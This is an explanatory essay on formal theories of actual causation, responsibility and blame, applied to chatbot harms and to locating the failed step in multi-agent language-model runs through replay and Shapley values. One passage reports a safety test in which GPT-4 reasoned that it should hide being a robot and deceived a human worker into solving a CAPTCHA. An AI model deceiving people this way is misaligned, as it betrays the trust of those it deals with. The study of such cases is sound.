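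An investigator usually wants all the causes, because missing one could let someone escape responsibility. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, the first algorithm guaranteed to find every actual cause under the modified definition and nothing else. Earlier exact methods returned only one smallest cause.

TrAC works backwards from the opposite outcome, which in our example is "the user does not take the wrong dose". It first finds every combination of values compatible with that outcome. It then goes through sets of earlier variables, tries each way of dividing a set into a suspected cause and variables to hold fixed, and looks up whether the opposite outcome is possible. Finally, it discards any cause that contains a smaller cause.

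In the worst case, the number of look-ups grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome, because each variable can be part of the suspected cause, held fixed, or left out. With 14 such variables, that is about 4.8 million look-ups. Shortcuts that preserve the guarantee usually avoid most of them.

Woydt and colleagues tested TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables, and it finished all of them on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Models with 15 variables took 0.3 seconds on average when links between variables were sparse and 773 seconds when they were dense. The computer ran out of memory at 16 variables. Each new variable doubles the storage required, so adding memory would not help much.

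That is enough for an incident that investigators can reduce to a dozen facts, but not for a long agent run with a variable for every step, let alone a training set. In the thousand-document case, a full list would contain more than 10²⁹⁰ causes, one for each group of 401 documents. We could describe them all in a sentence only because the documents are interchangeable.

### Verdicts that depend on the variables

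TrAC also needs a complete model to start from, and its guarantee covers only the causes in that model. If we leave R out of the backup-page model, H becomes "C or B", the same equation as in the two-document case. The unread page then counts as a cause under the original definition and as part of a cause under the modified one. The model with R is clearly better here, because R represents a real fact, whether the user read the page.

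Adding a variable can also mislead. In the two-document case, suppose we add N = X2 and not X1, meaning that the second document supplies the error when the first is absent, and write Y = X1 or N. Y takes the same value as before for every combination of documents. But the equations now match the backup-page case, so the first document is a cause and the second is not even part of one. Halpern, who gives a forest-fire version of this example, considers this result a feature, because including N signals that we care only about whether the outcome was due to X1. But in a dispute between the two documents' authors, the second could escape responsibility by choosing to include N.

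The values that a variable can take also affect what counts as a cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could instead have given no poison, hers is a cause under the modified definition and Jane's is not part of one. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's poison becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie could have done. He proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was.

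Halpern accepts the dependence. Using a similar example about two polluters, he argues that the possible values should match the options people really had, so a factory with only an on-off switch needs a different model from one that can adjust its discharge. This guides how to build the model but does not really answer Dyrkolbotn, who objects that Julie's options should not matter at all. If only one company's pollution would have killed the fish by itself, Halpern admits that the right answer is unclear and suggests turning to degrees of responsibility and blame.

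### Identical equations and different intuitions

Even with the right variables, the equations may not be enough to identify the causes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a harmless question while a safety filter is on. The conversation ends safely if the question is harmless or the filter is on, so the equation is the same as in the two-document case. Under the original definition, the filter is a cause of the safe ending, and under the modified definition, it is part of a cause. Most people would say the filter did nothing. The standard example is a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned.

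As Halpern points out, any definition that uses only the equations must give the same answer in cases like these. He and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of how normal situations are. A contingency counts only if the situation it leads to is at least as normal as what actually happened. A harmful question with no filter running is less normal than a harmless question with a filter running, so the filter gets no credit. A training set with no false doses is at least as normal as one with two, so the two documents still count as causes.

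A modeller can now reject almost any causal claim by calling the necessary contingency abnormal. Halpern acknowledges this, but says that psychology and law limit what a modeller can call abnormal. People judge normality by how often things happen, by moral rules and by conventions, and the law sets its own standards. For example, if a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, we can call the belt a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law requires. If the belt met the standard, we can blame the force of the crash instead.

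A harder case for normality involves a railway engineer who flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way, and few people would say the flip caused it to arrive. But if we include variables for which track the train took, the modified definition counts the flip as a cause, because the train never arrives if we undo the flip while holding fixed that the train was not on the left track. The chatbot's answer counted as a cause by the same reasoning, and if we take the page's availability for granted, the equations are the same too.

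Halpern rejects the train contingency because a train that ignores its switch is abnormal. To keep the verdict on the chatbot, we have to say it is normal enough for a user who gets no answer from it to never look one up elsewhere. That is plausible for most users, but less so for one who always checks online.

### Starting from sufficiency

Sander Beckers bases his account of causation on sufficiency, and he gives sufficiency the formal definition that the NESS test lacks. The values of some variables are *directly sufficient* for another variable's value if that variable's equation produces the value whatever values the remaining variables take. Woydt and colleagues explain that chains of direct sufficiency form what Beckers calls strong sufficiency.

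In the backup-page case, the chatbot's answer is directly sufficient for the user to take the wrong dose. The page starts no chain of events leading to that dose, because the user reads it only if the chatbot does not answer. This gives Wright's verdict without an open-ended list of conditions.

We can add a counterfactual condition, so that X is a cause only if some alternative to X would not have passed the NESS test for the same outcome. The train switch then correctly fails, because leaving it alone would also have brought the train in. But the chatbot's answer wrongly fails too, because without it the user would have gone to the page. If we require only that the alternative would not have worked *along the same path*, the chatbot's answer passes again, but so does the switch. Sufficiency gives a clearer account of the unread page, but it can't distinguish two cases with the same equations.

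### Adding chance

The definitions so far assume that the equations fix every outcome, but chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. One solution is to treat the random draw as a background condition. We can then work out whether X was a cause for each possible draw, and add up the probabilities of the draws where it was.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose 70% of the time if a certain document is in its training data and 20% of the time if it is not. The document was present and the chatbot gave the wrong dose. If every random draw that produces the error without the document also produces it with the document, the probability that the error would not have happened without the document is 50/70, or about 71%. If the draws with and without the document are independent, that probability is 80%. Running both versions of the chatbot many times would reveal the 70% and the 20%,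 but not which assumption is right.

Other researchers put the chance in the equations themselves, so the same causes can lead to different outcomes. Woydt and colleagues list both approaches among the most pressing open problems for TrAC.

### Signs of a bad model

The verdict depends heavily on the causal model, so it is useful to change the model in ways that should not matter and check whether the verdict changes. If two contributors had the same role, swapping their labels should not affect the verdict. In the two-document case with the variable N, swapping the labels makes the second document the cause instead of the first, so the modeller introduced the difference between them.

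Adding an option that nobody took should not usually change what counts as a cause either. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the updated definition, the votes for B are not causes of A's victory, as we would expect. But if we add a third candidate who gets no votes, the votes for B become causes, because we can now imagine eight of A's voters switching to the newcomer. A would then win outright only if B's voters stayed with B. The modified definition avoids this result because it does not allow imaginary vote switching as a contingency.

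A variable can also be defined in a way that presupposes the cause. We could give the bottle three states, intact, shattered by Suzy's rock and shattered by Billy's, instead of modelling whether each rock hit. This gives the right verdict, but Halpern says it borders on cheating, because we must already know the cause to choose the bottle's state. An incident report with a field for "harm due to the chatbot" has the same problem.

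The most useful check is to add an observable intermediate step to the model, such as whether the user opened the page. If this changes the verdict, the simpler model left out something important, and the investigator should find out what happened at that step before naming a cause. If no record of the step exists, the investigator should give a separate verdict for each possibility. For example, if the user had already read the page and decided on the dose before the chatbot answered, the page would be the cause and the chatbot's answer would be an unused backup.

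## Dividing responsibility and adding what the agent knew

To split a bill, an insurer needs to know how much each cause contributed. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition only classifies something as part of a cause or not, so it treats one document of two the same as one of a thousand, though the one of two surely mattered more. Two measures provide numbers: the Shapley value divides an outcome into shares, and the degree of responsibility scores how close each contributor came to being decisive. Neither depends on what anyone knew, so measures of blame add the agent's beliefs.

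### The Shapley value

Suppose the contributors arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the change its arrival makes to the outcome (its marginal contribution). A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the outcome when only the contributors in the set S are present and a baseline replaces the others. With n contributors, the share of contributor i is

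φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of contributors that excludes i, and |S| is the number of contributors in S. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S.

In the two-document case, whichever document arrives first produces the error and the other adds nothing. Each arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. In the thousand-document case, the 600th document to arrive gets all the credit. Every document is equally likely to be the 600th, so each gets 1/1000.

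The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has certain attractive properties. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, rely on three axioms that the game theorist Peyton Young used in 1985:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- Symmetry: renaming the contributors does not change their shares.
- Strong monotonicity: if a contributor adds at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

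Efficiency is open to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has its own share of it. On that view, there is no correct way to divide responsibility for some group failures, though an insurer may still have to choose a division.

### Degree of responsibility

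Chockler and Halpern instead define a contributor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed for the contributor to pass the but-for test. A contributor that is not a cause has degree 0.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make the result 6–5, so every voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, no one has to switch, so each winning voter has degree 1. In the thousand-document case, we would have to remove 400 other documents before any one of the remaining 600 is decisive, so each document has degree 1/401.

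| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote, each voter | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 vote, each winning voter | 1 | 1/6 |
| Two documents, each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Thousand documents, each | 1/401 | 1/1000 |
| Backup page: the chatbot's answer | 1 or 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Backup page: the unread page | 0 | 1/2 |

Both measures lose information. Suppose the chatbot had repeated the error only if both documents stated it. Each document's degree of responsibility would rise from 1/2 to 1, but its Shapley value would still be 1/2, so a developer could not tell from the Shapley value whether correcting one document would have stopped the chatbot from repeating the error. The degree of responsibility, however, does not distinguish a sole voter who decides an election 1–0 from a winning voter in a 100–99 election, since it is 1 for both. Chockler and Halpern accept that the second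 voter may feel less responsible, and they suggest capturing this with the Shapley value, which is 1 in the first election and 1/100 in the second. They also admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

Their basic measure ignores how large each contribution was. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load would have broken it, both have degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest dividing a contributor's weight by that weight plus the weight of the other changes needed, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. (In their own version of the example the porch could have held either load alone, so by their definition both people should have degree 1, not the 1/2 they report.)

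### Half the credit for an unread page

The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem with the Shapley value. In the backup-page case, as with the two documents, either contributor alone is enough to produce the wrong dose, so the page is assigned half the responsibility even though nobody read it.

Averaging differently would not help. The function v records only which combinations of contributors lead to the wrong dose, and swapping the chatbot and the page leaves it unchanged. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must therefore give each of them 1/2, so it cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination.

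The degree of responsibility does better because it starts from a judgment about what caused the outcome, and the page is not a cause. The chatbot's answer has degree 1 if we can hold fixed that the user did not read the page. Chockler and Halpern note that a contingency like this may be unreasonable. In their rock-throwing example, it requires Billy, whose aim is perfect, to miss. If we rule out such contingencies, we have to make one change, removing the page, and the answer's degree falls to 1/2.

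An investigator who needs to divide responsibility can exclude the contributors that are not causes and compute Shapley values for the rest. But if the calculation still treats the page as a working backup, the user takes the wrong dose with or without the chatbot, so the chatbot's share is 0. The investigator must also hold fixed that the user did not read the page, which gives the chatbot all of the responsibility.

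### Scores that add up to more than 1

The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have degrees of responsibility that add up to 6, and the thousand documents have degrees that add up to about 2.5. Totals above 1 are a problem when someone has to divide a fixed sum, though not for a developer who wants to know how many other things would have to change before a fix worked. If six companies each had degree 1 for a $60,000 loss and each paid its degree times the loss, the victim would collect $360,000.

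Dividing each degree by the total makes the shares add up to 1 but can give a poor split. Suppose document A can produce an error alone, documents B and C can produce it only together, and all three are present. Each document becomes decisive if one other document is removed, so each has degree 1/2 and gets a share of 1/3. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, which seems fairer because A doesn't need another document to produce the error.

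Courts do not always want to divide responsibility. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of the liable parties. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that individual degrees of responsibility are more likely to matter afterwards, when the party that paid tries to recover some of the money from the others.

### Degree of blame

Both measures assume that we know all the relevant facts, but an agent has to act before it knows them. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the agent should expect. We list the situations the agent considers possible before acting, find the act's degree of responsibility in each, and take the average:

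degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

In the firing squad with one live rifle among ten, each marksman considers ten situations, one for each rifle that might be live. His degree of responsibility is 1 in the situation where his own rifle is live and 0 in the other nine. If he thinks all ten are equally likely, his degree of blame is 1/10. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that his own rifle is live, his degree of blame is 1/2. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks has degree of blame 0, even if his shot kills the prisoner.

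If we judge agents by their own beliefs, false confidence can excuse them, so we may prefer to use the beliefs they should have had. A doctor who overlooks a well-documented side effect gets no blame if we use his own beliefs, but a lot if we use the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature.

The answer changes again if we use beliefs formed after the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe's insecticide raises Glenn's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before the outcome is known, the spraying costs Glenn $30 on average. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spray, so Joe's share of the damage is $100.

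### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask how much the agent thought it could have lowered the chance of the outcome, and at what cost. The blameworthiness of act a, compared with an alternative a′, is

max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)) × [N − max(0, cost of a′ − cost of a)] / N

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. N must be larger than any of the costs, and whoever makes the judgement chooses its value. The larger N is, the less an agent can use cost as an excuse.

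For example, suppose a company thinks its chatbot has a 10% chance of giving a user the wrong dose, and a pharmacist's check would lower this to 2% at an extra cost of 30. The company's blameworthiness is 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056 if N is 100, and 0.08 × 0.97, or about 0.078, if N is 1,000.

This formula gives a strange result when there is a backup. Suppose all ten marksmen have live bullets and each is certain that the others will fire. No marksman thinks he can affect whether the prisoner dies, so each has blameworthiness 0. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would be 1/10, because nine others would have to hold their fire before one shot became decisive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a score of 0 for an agent who is certain of the backup, but they doubt that such certainty is realistic. For example, if an army would probably install a candidate if he lost an election, a voter who helps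 him win still has a little blameworthiness, because the army might fail.

### When everyone has an excuse

An agent's blameworthiness can be implausibly low even when the agent is only nearly certain that their choice will make no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects that ten others will overfish, so he does too, and each has blameworthiness close to 0 for the fish dying.

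Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by scoring the group first. The score depends on how much the fishermen could have lowered the chance of disaster by coordinating, and how hard that would have been. The group has little blameworthiness if no two of them spoke the same language, and a lot if they could easily have set up a system of fines. Friedenberg and Halpern then score every smaller group in the same way, use these scores as v(S), and divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members with the Shapley value.

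They apply this to a committee of seven that rejects a bill because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote cost only 500, the committee's score would stay the same but hers would rise to 0.120. If pressure added only 3n points, the committee's score would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly to 0.079 because her vote would matter more.

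The members' scores need not add up to the committee's total when each score is based on that member's own beliefs. The method also needs a cost for every form of coordination, which would be hard to estimate for a real group. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) sets a stricter condition, under which an agent or group is to blame only if it could have prevented the outcome, knew that it could, and knew how. This would excuse fishermen who had never worked out how to stop the overfishing.

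Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, deals with certain backups without using groups. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it controlled the act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other act would have been better in one of two ways:

- It would have made the outcome less likely.
- It would have left the outcome equally likely, but with less chance that the agent's own act would be the cause.

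A marksman who is certain the others will fire meets the second condition, because he could have chosen not to fire. So does a developer who releases a chatbot that gives a wrong dose, certain that its users would otherwise have found the same dose on a web page.

Beckers gives priority to the chance of the outcome because agents can sometimes avoid causing a harm by making it more likely. In his example, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb, and he flips a second switch that makes the explosion certain. The wiring makes his switch a cause only if the colleague does nothing, so flipping it has a 40% chance of causing the explosion. Leaving it off would have had a 60% chance, because one of the detonators works only when the switch is off. Under an earlier account by Braham and van Hees, which considers only the chance of causing the outcome, he is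 not responsible, even though he raised the risk from 60% to 100%.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the chance of the outcome to α times the increase in the chance of causing it. For the developer who is certain about the web page, the first increase is 0 and the second is 1, so the degree is α. Whoever applies the formula chooses α, so it shows that the developer has some responsibility but not how much.

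### Intention

An agent may foresee a harm without intending it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one does not intend the one death, because they would have diverted it even if that person were going to survive. They are still fully blameworthy for the death in the formal sense, because they could have prevented it.

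This rough rule fails for an agent with two sufficient motives. Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella, and would have planted it to kill either one alone. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the rule implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Here the set contains both deaths, so Louis intended both.

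The verdict about intention can depend on which variables the model uses. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. The agent intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them. Choosing the variables for an AI system would require evidence about which possibilities the system distinguishes.

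### Decisions in sequence

The examples so far mostly involve one decision per agent. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study agents that act repeatedly, each seeing only part of the situation. They argue that a definition of causation for such settings should have two properties.

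The first, counterfactual eligibility, allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the counterfactual case. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass of water, and would have poisoned it at a second opportunity if it had still been clean. The victim would have survived only if the assassin had not poisoned the water the first time and had also done nothing at the second opportunity. The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore counts the later inactivity as part of the cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat it as a contingency instead, because the assassin did nothing after seeing that the water was already poisoned, and would have seen clean water in the counterfactual case.

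The second property, actual cause-witness minimality, requires that the cause and its contingency together contain no smaller pair that would also work. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the victim's death if we hold fixed that the poison is in the wine. But changing the assassin's action alone would save the victim, so the second property excludes the bodyguard's choice.

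Triantafyllou and colleagues also criticise Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for two reasons. It uses only the cause that gives an agent its highest score, so it ignores how many causes the agent took part in. It also lets an agent lower its score by planning more harm. An assassin with one opportunity has degree 1, but an assassin who would have tried again has degree 1/2, because we must change a second action to save the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead average over causes and contingencies, with weights the user chooses. They do not lower an agent's score when a contingency changes that agent's own actions, so both assassins have degree 1.

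Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. They used 50 games of each length from four to eight rounds, all of which the agents' team failed to win. In most six-round games, where the two agents take 12 actions in total, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition violated the first property for at least two actions, and the but-for definition did so for at least three. Correcting the violations changed the agents' combined degrees of responsibility, and the largest change in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The results show that the choice of definition can matter a lot in practice, but they do not show which definition is right, because the researchers proposed the properties themselves. The method also requires full knowledge of the agents' policies and the random events, and it searches exhaustively through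 alternative actions.

### Applying the measures to language-model agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies degrees of responsibility to teams of language models and robots. Every message in the system carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages it acts on. After an accident, the system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which removes unused backups. It then gives each remaining cause a degree of 1 divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number held fixed. If two commands were each sufficient, each gets 1/2. In the backup-page case, the chatbot's answer would also get 1/2 because we have to hold one variable fixed, while the page would get 0.

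The system reports a cause only after rerunning the events without it and checking that the risk of the outcome falls. It reports rule-breaking separately from causation, because an agent may break a rule without affecting the outcome, or follow every rule and still be part of a cause.

Du and Chen's system assigned responsibility within teams of language models solving mathematics problems with about a third of the error of a language-model judge. On a benchmark based on public records of robot accidents, it recovered the planted responsibility exactly. It also assigned no responsibility for genuine accidents, whereas the judges always assigned it to someone. Exact reruns require fixed model weights and controlled randomness, so the evidence is only statistical for models hosted by another company.

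Other researchers divide responsibility using the Shapley value. Shah considers an agent's run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. If we test each step while keeping the other bad, both look fully responsible and their effects add up to about 2. If we redraw the other step as well, both look almost irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each step 1/2. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for failures among agents, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) turns them into training signals.

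However, the order of work in such teams is rarely arbitrary. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's contribution depends on the workflow, in which some messages must come before others. An average over every possible team may include teams that have a checker but no work for it to check. The shares will also change if the grader scores the same output differently each time.

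### Can a language model have the required beliefs and intentions?

Assigning these shares doesn't require an account of what a model believed, but judging blameworthiness and intention does. Beckers requires only minimal agency, and he counts any action that results from a program running correctly as under the system's control. This settles control by stipulation, but his belief condition still needs a source of probabilities.

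Intention may be easier to test through behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues (2024) define it so that researchers can test for it by guaranteeing an outcome in advance and seeing whether the system changes what it does. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives an example in which a user tells GPT-4 about a heart attack and GPT-4 advises calling an ambulance. If GPT-4 changes its advice when the user says an ambulance is already coming, by this definition it intended the user to call one.

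The test does not depend on whether the model is conscious. But Ward and colleagues say their definition assumes that the system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and that it is unclear to what extent language models do this. A model that changes its answer after a small rewording may pass the test in one conversation and fail it in the next.

A model's written reasoning may also provide evidence. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and then deceived the worker. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the model as having something like an intention in a limited sense, since the deception served a goal that came from a human prompt.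 In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, we would also need to know whether the model would have lied if the worker had been going to help anyway.

For most investigations, it is more practical to use the beliefs of the people who built or deployed the system. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes models of liability that require actual knowledge from those based on which consequences were reasonably foreseeable. Investigators can apply the second kind without establishing what any person or AI system actually believed, because they can get the probabilities from test results and documentation.

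Suppose a company tested its chatbot and found that it gave the wrong dose 3% of the time, but the team that released it never read the test report and assumed the rate was 0.1%. A free check would have caught every error. For a wrong dose given to one particular user, the team's blameworthiness is 0.001 based on what it believed and 0.03 based on what it should have believed. If the outcome is instead that at least one of 1,000 users gets a wrong dose, and the errors are independent, the scores are about 0.63 and almost 1. Here the score depends as much on how the outcome is described as on which beliefs are used, so a blameworthiness score means little unless both are stated.

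## Finding the step or agent that made a run fail

A failed run by an AI agent may contain several steps where a correction would have made the run succeed. In Who&When, an early benchmark of failed runs, Zhang, Yin and colleagues call the earliest of these steps the decisive error and hold the agent that took it responsible.

Suppose a user asks two agents, a planner and an analyst, for a company's total sales in 2025 (an invented example):

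1. The planner lists the files in a folder.
2. The planner tells the analyst to use a draft file that lacks the December figures.
3. The analyst adds up the figures without noticing the gap.
4. The analyst reports the total, which is too low.

Correcting the total at step 4 would make the run succeed, and so would choosing the final file at step 2. Step 2 counts as the cause of the failure because it is the earliest such step, so the planner is responsible and not the analyst who passed on the result.

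The definition doesn't specify what counts as a correction. Listing the files at step 1 was not a mistake, but the run would also have succeeded if the planner had asked the user at that step which file to use. Someone therefore has to decide which steps were errors before using the test to find the earliest one.

It also works poorly when there are two errors. If the analyst had also added up the figures wrongly, correcting either error alone would still give a wrong total, so neither step would be decisive. For failures with several causes, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That works if the score gives partial credit, but here the total is either right or wrong, so correcting one error doesn't reduce the failure at all.

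### Rerunning from a chosen step

To test a suspected step by replay:

1. Define an outcome score, such as 1 if the total matches the company's accounts and 0 if not.
2. Restore the run to the chosen step, including the messages, the files and the state of any running programs.
3. Change one thing.
4. Let the agents continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
5. Do the same number of reruns with the recorded step left as it was, and compare the success rates.

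A rerun can go differently even if nobody changes anything. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that reruns of coding agents sometimes diverged before the researchers had intervened.

Suppose all 20 reruns with the final sales file succeed, and 2 of 20 succeed with the draft, both times because the analyst notices the gap. The difference in success rate is 90 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64 to 97. If 18 of the 20 reruns with the draft had succeeded, the difference would be 10 points and the interval would include zero. The planner's choice would then have mattered little, and the original run would have failed mainly because the analyst missed something it usually catches.

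Shah defines five changes that an investigator can make at a step:

| Change | In the sales example |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The planner chooses a file again |
| Force an action | The planner chooses the final file |
| Replace a tool's result | The folder listing shows only the final file |
| Edit the history | An earlier message warns that the draft is incomplete |
| Swap the model | A different model takes over from step 2 |

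Forcing the right action shows whether a correction would have helped, while redrawing the action shows whether the agent did worse than it usually does. If the planner chose the draft every time, redrawing step 2 would never fix the run, but forcing the right choice always would. Shah's method for finding causes uses redrawing. *AgenTracer* (2025), which labels failed runs automatically, replaces the agent's action with a correct one.

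Other methods estimate the result of a rerun instead of running the agents again. Wang and colleagues have a language model write corrected steps and estimate how they would change the outcome. This takes less compute than a rerun, but a wrong estimate looks the same as a correct one.

### Why redrawing an early step can mislead

Redrawing a step also redraws every step after it. Suppose the planner chooses the draft half the time, the analyst notices the gap 10% of the time, and nothing else can go wrong. For the failed run above, the long-run success rates are:

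| Step | If we redraw the step | If we keep the step and rerun the rest | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the files | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| 2. Choose the draft | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| 3. Miss the gap | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| 4. Report the total | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Redrawing step 1 rescues 55% of runs, the same share as redrawing step 2, but only because it gives the planner another chance to choose the right file.

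Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This step is the *point of commitment*, the last point at which deciding again can still rescue the run. If the analyst at step 3 could never notice the gap, we would correctly blame step 2. If the analyst has a 10% chance of noticing it, the answer depends on how many times we rerun step 3. With 2 rescues in 20 reruns, the interval would probably include zero and we would blame step 2. With 20 rescues in 200, the interval would exclude zero and we would blame step 3, although the planner's choice at step 2 did much more damage.

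In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead measure the drop in the last column. They estimate the agent's chance of success before and after each recorded step, and call the step with the largest drop decisive. In a failed run the drops add up to the chance of success at the start, so dividing a drop by that starting chance gives its share of the loss. Here step 2 accounts for 82% (45/55) and step 3 for 18%.

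### When two steps fail together

The sales run fails only if the planner chooses badly and the analyst misses the gap. Shah uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for this kind of joint failure, and checks the method on an artificial model with two such steps and a third that has no effect. The figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both therefore lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, and the method divides that drop of 0.91 between them.

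If we keep one step bad and redraw the other, the chance of failure falls from 100% to 30%. Each step gets an effect of 0.70, and the two add up to 1.40, which is too much. This sum gets closer to 2 as errors become rarer. If we instead start from redrawing both steps, keeping one bad raises the chance of failure only from 9% to 30%. Each step gets 0.21, which is too little.

The Shapley value averages 0.70 and 0.21, giving each step 0.455. Shah's program, which estimates the value from random samples, found 0.44 and 0.45.

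Shen and colleagues' drops would be 0.21 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, because the run depended on the later step by the time it went wrong. If the two errors had happened in the opposite order, the drops would swap. A developer deciding where to restart the agent needs the drops, since they follow the run as it happened. The Shapley value is better for measuring how much each step contributed regardless of order, but it takes many more reruns, and Shah has validated it only on artificial models.

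### Checking that the restored run matches the original

A rerun is evidence about the original run only if the restored state matches the original state at that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so there was no randomness from a language model.

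The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones and used the same random seed, but 9 of the 24 diverged from the original run at the 5% failure rate, and 20 of the 24 did at the 20% rate. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers. The snapshots did not record how much of that sequence the run had already used, so the restored copies started from the wrong place in it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 matched the original run at both rates.

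Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. The five copies restored from each snapshot always matched, because they all started from the same wrong state. The final grade never changed, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. The experiment shows that a snapshot can be incomplete, but not how often that would lead someone to blame the wrong step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure the effect on agents that run on language models.

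They propose that anyone who reports a cause based on replay should also report a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. An investigator who wants to know what would have happened with exactly the same random events needs restored runs to match the originals exactly. One who compares success rates only needs restored runs to succeed about as often as unedited live runs, within a margin chosen in advance.

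An exact match may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. Shah notes that such models can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word. The server processes requests in batches, and batch size affects rounding in the model's calculations. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of the four calls they could compare gave the same answer twice, while all 34 did on a server they controlled.

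Few researchers restore a run this fully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found 22 papers that changed something partway through a run and continued from there, but only one that restored the full working state. The other model found 13 and three. These counts are rough because the models read only summaries of the papers. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, including Shah's, comes with a measured certificate.

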